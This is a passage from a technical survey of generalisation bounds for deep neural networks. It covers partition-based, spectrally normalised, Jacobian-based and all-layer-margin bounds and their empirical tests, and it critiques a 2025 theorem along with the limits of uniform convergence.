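Than and colleagues computed their bounds for 20 pretrained networks, using all 1.28 million training images. They divided the input space into 10,000 cells around randomly chosen validation images and set $\delta = 0.01$. For the occupied-cell term, they used the refined version in Theorem 2 of Kawaguchi and colleagues, which weights each cell by its average loss and so is smaller for accurate networks.

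The table gives the bounds on the error rate for three of these networks. The "average difference" column replaces $\varepsilon_i$ with the average difference in loss between a training point and a new example in the same cell (Theorem 5). The "average loss" column uses $\sum_i q_ia_i$ and drops the training loss (Theorem 6).

| Network | Validation error | Worst cell | Average of $\varepsilon_i$ | Average difference | Average loss |
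|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 V1 | 30.2% | 1.527 | 1.527 | 0.917 | 0.625 |
| ResNet152 V2 | 17.7% | 1.337 | 1.333 | 0.552 | 0.468 |
| Swin Transformer B V2 | 15.9% | 1.345 | 1.342 | 0.551 | 0.444 |

Averaging $\varepsilon_i$ over the cells hardly helped. A cell contains 128 training images on average, and the Swin Transformer misclassifies 6.4% of them. If the mistakes were spread evenly, only about 0.02% of cells would contain none, and $\varepsilon_i$ would almost certainly be 1 in the rest. The measured average was 0.997. The cells also don't separate the labels. Separating them would create ten million cells, about eight for every training image.

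The other two columns contain bounds below 1 for all 20 networks, and Than and colleagues call the quantities behind them excellent estimates of the true error. These quantities include the true error itself. Under the 0-1 loss, if a cell has training error $t$ and true error $a$, the average difference is $t(1-a) + a(1-t)$. Adding the training error gives $a + 2t - 2at$. For the Swin Transformer, $a = 0.163$ and $t = 0.064$, which gives 0.270, the reported value before the occupied-cell term. Without that term, this bound is the true error plus nearly twice the training error, and the bound in the last column is the true error weighted by the training counts. The occupied-cell term adds the remaining 0.28 in both cases.

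The true error in each cell is unknown, so Than and colleagues estimated it from the 50,000 validation images, about five per cell. The theorems don't account for sampling error in these estimates. For the columns that use the largest difference in a cell, any sampling error makes the estimate too low, since five images rarely include the worst one.

With the same 50,000 images and confidence, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the Swin Transformer's error by 16.6%, while the cell-based bound is 44.4%. The version without $K$ would reduce the occupied-cell term from 0.28 to 0.09 and the cell-based bound to about 26%, but a test-set estimate would still be simpler and tighter.

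Than and colleagues varied the number of cells on CIFAR-10. The results for an 18-layer residual network with 94.2% validation accuracy show the same trade-off between the two terms as the original theorem. The last column gives the sum when the version without $K$ replaces their occupied-cell term.

| Cells | Training error plus average $\varepsilon_i$ | Occupied-cell term | Sum | Sum, version without $K$ |
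|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.018 | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 1.22 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 2.30 | 2.58 | 0.75 |

The 0.75 in the last row is below 1, but CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 validation images, or about one per cell. A single image gives little information about the worst example in its cell, so the true average of $\varepsilon_i$ is probably much higher than 0.28.

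Averaging the $\varepsilon_i$ helps more when the loss can take many values. Than and colleagues also tested principal component analysis, which compresses images by keeping only the directions in which they vary most. The loss is minus the squared length of the compressed image, so it is never positive. With 100 directions on CIFAR-10, the validation loss was −864. The training loss plus the worst $\varepsilon_i$ was 2,127, which is vacuous because the loss cannot exceed zero. Using the average of $\varepsilon_i$ instead gave −616. Neither figure includes the occupied-cell term, which can be ten times the largest possible magnitude of the loss with 50,000 images and 10,000 occupied cells.

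### Dropping ε altogether

In the 2025 follow-up, Than and Phan removed $\varepsilon$ and the need for validation images. Their Theorem 2 bounds the true error by the training error plus a term that depends only on how many training points fall in each cell. For ImageNet they used 200 cells and a confidence of 95%. With randomly placed cell centres, the term is 36.65 percentage points for all 30 networks. When the centres come from clustering the validation images, it is about 26.5 points, which gives the bound of 30% for the large vision transformer.

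The theorem can't be right as stated. It is meant to hold for any model, however the model depends on the training set. A model that classifies every training image correctly and every other image wrongly has a training error of 0, so the theorem bounds its true error by 36.65% with 95% confidence, but its true error is 100%.

A network that fits random labels is a more realistic example. Random labels don't change the images or the cell counts, so the term is again 36.65 points. The training error is close to 0, but the error on new images is 99.9% because there are 1,000 classes.

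If we split the error by cell, the cell counts control the difference between $p_i$ and $q_i$, but the loss on new points in a cell can still be far from the loss on the training points there. Xu and Mannor needed $\varepsilon$ to limit this gap in loss, and nothing in Than and Phan's theorem replaces it. The mistake is probably in the step that Than and Phan describe as the key novelty of their proof, where they condition on the trained model and then treat it as fixed. Once we condition on the trained model, the training points are no longer independent draws from the distribution. The memorising model, for example, reveals the whole training set.

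We know from the validation set that the 30 networks have true errors below their bounds, but the theorem adds no guarantee. Than and Phan also report that, across six networks, a weighted sum of the errors in the cells has a correlation of 0.986 with test error. They computed this sum from the ImageNet validation images, so it is itself a kind of test error, and we would expect a high correlation.

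Göring and colleagues avoid the problem because they compute their bound only from images outside the reference set.

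## Bounds that use the norms of the layers

The number of cells in a partition bound grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension $k$. Bartlett and colleagues keep the Lipschitz constant but do not use a partition. They count how many different functions a network can compute, up to a small error, and use limits on the weights to keep that count low.

### Counting functions instead of cells

A bound that holds for a whole class of functions depends on the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class to within some error $\tau$. For the class of all functions with Lipschitz constant $L$ on a $k$-dimensional cube, this logarithm is of order $(L/\tau)^k$, because such a function can take nearly independent values in about that many cells. Xu and Mannor's proof has the same problem, since it must allow for all $2^K$ unions of its $K$ cells.

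A layer with limited weights has much less freedom. Take a layer with $d$ inputs and $h$ units, and let $a$ be the sum of the lengths of the rows of its weight matrix (one row per unit). Suppose the inputs have length at most $B$. After a suitable rescaling, the matrix is a weighted average of $2dh$ simple matrices that each have a single nonzero entry. If we draw $j$ of these at random and average them, the layer's outputs change by roughly $aB/\sqrt{j}$. So $j = (aB/\tau)^2$ draws are enough, and there are at most $(2dh)^j$ possible results. The logarithm of the count is therefore about

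$$\left(\frac{aB}{\tau}\right)^2\ln(2dh).$$

The exponent is 2 in any dimension, and the number of inputs appears only inside a logarithm. With $aB/\tau = 10$ and 784 inputs and units, the expression is about 1,400. For all Lipschitz functions on a ten-dimensional cube with $L/\tau = 10$, the corresponding quantity is of order $10^{10}$.

In a deep network, each layer can multiply the approximation error from earlier layers by its spectral norm. Early layers therefore need finer approximations, which is why the product of the spectral norms appears in the bound.

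### The spectrally normalised bound

Let $W_1,\dots,W_D$ be the weight matrices and $M_1,\dots,M_D$ reference matrices chosen before training. Write $\|A\|_{\text{row}}$ for the sum of the lengths of the rows of $A$. If the activations have slope at most 1, the spectral complexity of the network is

$$R = \left(\prod_{i=1}^D\|W_i\|\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^D\left(\frac{\|W_i-M_i\|_{\text{row}}}{\|W_i\|}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

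With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every network and every threshold $s>0$ at once,

$$\text{error rate} \le \text{share of training points with score gap at most } s \;+\; \tilde O\!\left(\frac{B\,R}{s\sqrt n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms, including the logarithm of the largest layer width.

The product of spectral norms is an upper limit on $L$. As in the margin bound, dividing by $s$ prevents rescaling the weights from improving the bound. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound with $s$ but without the norms would be invalid. The second factor in $R$ measures how far the trained weights are from the reference matrices. These can be the random initial weights, and Bartlett and colleagues suggest the identity matrix for residual networks.

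The second factor can be large even when the product of the spectral norms is 1. This happens in a network with five layers of 784 units whose weight matrices have orthonormal rows. Each matrix has $\|W_i\|_{\text{row}} = 784$, so with $M_i = 0$ the second factor is $5^{3/2}\times784$, or about 8,770. With $B = s = 1$ and 60,000 training points, $R/\sqrt n$ is 36, so the bound is vacuous even before constants are included. If the rows of $W_i - M_i$ had a total length of only 10 in each layer, $R/\sqrt n$ would be 0.46. The bound therefore depends on depth and width unless training moves the weights very little.

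The spectral bound depends much less strongly on the Lipschitz constant $L$ than the margin bound of Sokolić and colleagues does. If $L$ doubles while the score gaps stay fixed, four times as much data returns the spectral bound to its previous value, compared with 1,024 times as much for the margin bound at $k=10$.

Bartlett and colleagues also prove that the product of norms is unavoidable if nothing else is known about the network. Their argument removes the activations, which leaves a linear function whose weight vector can have a norm as large as the product.

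They tested the bound on AlexNet, a convolutional network, without regularisation. On CIFAR-10, the score gaps were similar for true and random labels. Once divided by the spectral complexity, the gaps were clearly smaller for random labels. The product of norms kept growing during training, but the normalised gaps converged, as did the difference between test and training error. This is good evidence that the bound reflects how hard a dataset is for one architecture. The evidence doesn't extend to comparisons between architectures, where Jiang and colleagues found that the spectral bound ranked 77% of pairs in the wrong order.

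### Why the Lipschitz constant alone is not enough

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, asked whether the norm-based bounds work only because they limit the Lipschitz constant. They measure a class by its capacity, roughly the number of training examples that guarantees generalisation. From Xu and Mannor's theorem, they get a capacity that can grow as

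$$\left(\frac{\prod_i\|W_i\|}{s}\right)^{d},$$

where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. This is exponential in both the input dimension and the depth. They conclude that "simply bounding the Lipschitz constant of the network is not enough" for reasonable capacity control, and that the norm-based bounds must rely on something more.

For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 coordinates, a ratio of only 2 gives a capacity of about $10^{925}$. Sokolić and colleagues can reply that the exponent should be the intrinsic dimension, which reduces the capacity to 67 million at $k=26$. But the earlier example of a loss that grows with the distance to the nearest training point shows that no proof from $L$ alone can remove this exponent. So the objection is correct, and the extra information that the norm-based bounds use is the limit on the weights.

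### Jacobians measured on the training data

The product of layer norms can exceed the measured Jacobian by many orders of magnitude. Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, replaced it with quantities measured at the training points. Let $\sigma$ be the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian between any two layers, and $t$ the largest length of any input or hidden-layer output. Both are maxima over the training set. For a network with $D$ weight matrices, smooth activations and no training errors, the leading term of their simplified bound is

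$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\left(\frac{\sigma}{s} + D^3\sigma^2\right)t\left(1+\sum_i\|W_i\|_{\text{row}}^{2/3}\right)^{3/2},$$

for $\sigma, t\ge1$. The depth now enters as a polynomial.

In a linear network that alternates between $\mathrm{diag}(2,\frac12)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(\frac12,2)$, any run of consecutive layers has spectral norm 1 or 2, so $\sigma = 2$ at every depth. For the input $(1,0)$, $t = 2$ and $s = 1$. With 20 layers, the factor in front of the weight norms is about 64,000 in the measured bound and $2^{19}$, or about 524,000, in the spectral bound. With 40 layers, the factors are 512,000 and $5.5\times10^{11}$. For the five orthonormal layers, the measured bound has a factor of 126 and the spectral bound has a factor of 1, so the measured bound is worse when the product of norms is small.

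The main difficulty in the proof is that $\sigma$ and $t$ depend on the training set, whereas the class of functions must be fixed beforehand. Wei and Ma solve this by changing the loss. They keep the original loss wherever the norms of the Jacobians and hidden layers stay below chosen limits, and raise it smoothly to 1 where any of these norms reaches twice its limit. The new loss is at least as large as the original everywhere and equal to it on the training set. It also changes slowly with the output of every layer, so the counting argument works without the product of norms.

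The theorem is consistent with the earlier example of a network that is flat at its training points and steep right beside them. Smooth activations limit how fast the Jacobian can change for given weights, so a network that does this at many training points needs large weights, which make the bound large. The theorem guarantees a low average error but does not certify a margin around any particular image.

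Wei and Ma also penalised the gradient of the score gap with respect to several hidden layers. This takes one backward pass and does not penalise changes that move all the outputs together. For a 16-layer network on CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced test error from 10.44% to 8.25% without data augmentation, and from 5.98% to 5.46% at a low learning rate.

### The all-layer margin

The proof for measured Jacobians is complicated, and Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, found a simpler route by changing the definition of the margin. They disturb the output of every layer at once. If $f_i$ is layer $i$ and $h_{i-1}$ the disturbed output of the previous layer, then

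$$h_i = f_i(h_{i-1}) + \delta_i\,\|h_{i-1}\|.$$

The all-layer margin $m(x)$ is the smallest value of $\sqrt{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^2}$ that makes the network misclassify $x$.

This definition stops errors from multiplying. Suppose we replace each $f_i$ with a slightly different layer $\hat f_i$, and the outputs of the two differ by at most $\Delta_i$ times the length of the input. A disturbance $\delta_i$ of length at most $\Delta_i$ can imitate the replacement exactly, so the margin changes by at most $\sqrt{\sum_i\Delta_i^2}$, however much the later layers stretch. If $C_i$ measures the complexity of layer $i$, then a network without training errors satisfies, up to constants, logarithms and a small extra term,

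$$\text{error rate} \lesssim \frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\frac{1}{m(x_j)^2}}.$$

The bound adds the complexities instead of multiplying them. It depends on an average over the margins, so a single point with a small margin loosens the bound only slightly. If 59,999 training points have a margin of 1 and one has a margin of 0.01, the second square root is 1.08. The bound of Sokolić and colleagues uses the smallest margin, so it would have to shrink its cells 100-fold.

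A large all-layer margin is a stronger condition than a large input margin. Moving the input by $\gamma$ changes the first layer's output by at most $\|W_1\|\gamma$, which is one of the allowed disturbances. An all-layer margin of $m$ therefore implies an input margin of at least $m\|x\|/\|W_1\|$. Using the all-layer margin removes the exponential dependence on $k$. The table compares the four bounds, leaving out constants and logarithms.

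| | Assumes | Measures | Rate in $n$ | Effect of stretching | Depth | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokolić and colleagues | An input margin at every training point | Jacobian around the training points, smallest score gap | $n^{-1/2}$ | $(L/s)^{k/2}$ | Only through $L/s$ | Exponential in $k$ |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Limited weight norms | Weight norms, score gaps | $n^{-1/2}$ | Product of norms over $s$ | Product, times up to $D^{3/2}$ | Through weight norms |
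| Wei and Ma, Jacobians | Smooth activations, no training errors | Jacobians and hidden layers at the training points, weight norms | $n^{-1/2}$ | Polynomial in $\sigma$ | Polynomial | Through weight norms |
| Wei and Ma, all-layer margin | No training errors | All-layer margins, layer complexities | $n^{-1/2}$ or faster | Through the margins | Sum over layers | Through layer complexities |

The faster rates in the last row are $n^{-q/(q+2)}$ for any whole number $q$. As $q$ grows, they approach $1/n$ but depend more heavily on the points with the smallest margins.

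The all-layer margin of a large network is hard to compute, so Wei and Ma bound it from below using Jacobians. They also perturb the hidden layers during training to increase it. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the error of a wide 16-layer residual network from 4.15% to 3.42%, and from 9.43% to 6.72% when 20% of the labels were random. Each figure is the best validation error from a single run, so it is somewhat optimistic.

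### Norms that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that the norm-based bounds can rise as training data are added, whereas a useful bound should fall. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST training sets of different sizes, with a batch size of 1. They stopped training when 99% of the training images had a score gap of at least 10.

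The test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$, where $n$ is the number of training images, while the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to $n$ and the distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$. The bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar one by Neyshabur and co-workers therefore rose as $n^{0.68}$. At these rates, with 16 times as many images, the test error falls by a factor of 3.3 and the bounds rise by a factor of 6.6.

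How the bounds change with $n$ depends on the training set-up. With a batch size of 32, the bounds fell as $n^{-0.23}$, while the test error fell as $n^{-0.44}$. For a network with one hidden layer of 50,000 units, the bounds were almost constant. With a width of 128 and small batches, they grew as $n^{0.94}$. In all these settings, the bounds did not fall as fast as the test error.

Replacing the product of norms with measured Jacobians may not solve the problem. If a bound is proportional to $d/\sqrt{n}$, where $d$ is the distance from the initial weights, and $d$ grows as $n^{0.4}$, the bound falls only as $n^{-0.1}$ even if everything else stays fixed. Halving it would take 1,024 times as much data.

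The margin bound would do much worse with the product in place of $L$. With the score gap fixed at 10 and $k = 10$, it would grow as $n^{4.5}$. The local Jacobian probably grows more slowly, but the experiment didn't measure it.

### A dataset that the classifier gets wrong

Nagarajan and Kolter attribute the failure to uniform convergence, the method behind all these bounds. A two-sided uniform bound limits the absolute difference between expected and training loss for every function in a class and every sample outside a set of probability $\delta$. They make their argument as strong as possible by shrinking the class to the functions that the algorithm returns on those samples.

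Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates and $d$ noise coordinates. The signal coordinates equal $2yu$, for a label $y=\pm1$ and a fixed vector $u$ of length $1/\sqrt n$, and the noise coordinates are Gaussian with a total variance of 32. One gradient step from zero sets the signal weights to $2nu$ and the noise weights to the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

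On a new point, the signal contributes $4y$ to the score. The noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/d}$. If $d = 1000n$, this is about 1 and the error rate is about 4 in 100,000. On a training point, the noise weights contain the point's own noise, which adds about $32y$, so the score is about $36y$.

If the sign of the noise is reversed in every training point, the scores become $4y - 32y = -28y$, so the classifier gets every one of these points wrong. The reversed dataset is as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric, so leaving out a few improbable datasets cannot exclude all the reversed ones. A two-sided bound must therefore allow for a classifier with a small true error $\epsilon$ and a loss of 1 on a typical dataset, which makes the bound at least $1-\epsilon$.

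The norm-based bound fails here too. The weight vector has norm $6\sqrt n$, the inputs have norm about 5.7 and the score gap $s$ is 36, so the product of the two norms divided by $s\sqrt n$ is about 0.94 for every $n$.

They found the same effect in a trained network with 100,000 hidden units. The two classes lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell as $n^{-0.5}$, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point. They conjecture that ordinary deep networks behave similarly, with a simple decision boundary overall and small distortions around the training points. The proof covers only specially constructed cases, and it doesn't rule out uniform convergence for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

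### What this means for partition bounds

Xu and Mannor's theorem is two-sided and holds for all functions at once, so the argument also applies to it. The random event in their proof depends only on the sample and the cells, so for most samples it holds for both the original and the reversed dataset. The linear classifier's decision is constant within $28/(6\sqrt n)$, or about $4.7/\sqrt n$, of each reversed point. If the cells separate the labels and are narrower than that, $\varepsilon = 0$ on the reversed dataset. The gap there is almost 1, so the square-root term must be at least that large. This term is the same for the original dataset, so the bound is vacuous there too.

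The argument doesn't rule out the one-sided bound for networks without training errors, which limits the expected error to $(K\ln2+\ln(1/\delta))/n$. That bound doesn't apply to the reversed dataset, where the classifier makes errors. It still fails in the example, because any two noise vectors are about 8 apart while the margins of the training points are only $6/\sqrt n$, so practically every new point falls in an empty cell.

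### Recent bounds

Many bounds still take the form of spectral complexity divided by a margin. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses this form in the PAC-Bayesian setting, where the bound applies to the average error of a randomised classifier.

*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) relies even less on the product of norms. Its bound for fully connected networks uses the whole spectrum of the features instead of one norm per layer, and it can be exponentially smaller than a representative bound based on spectral norms. It holds simultaneously for every trained network, with a separate value for each. Nagarajan and Kolter's argument also covers bounds with a different value for each function. A bound can avoid this argument if its value also depends on the training sample, because it may then be small on the original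 dataset and large on the reversed one.

A different approach is to analyse the training algorithm itself, as *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) does for networks trained by gradient descent. One step of the proof covers the input space with balls, and the covering number is exponential in both the depth $D$ and the number of input coordinates $d$. But the proof needs only the logarithm of this number, because it compares averages over a layer's random initial weights for all pairs of inputs at once and doesn't need a training point in every ball. For a network of width $h$, the resulting error is of order

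$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,D\,\ln^2 h}{h}}.$$

With 784 inputs and five layers, this falls below 1 only at a width of about 700,000, before constants.
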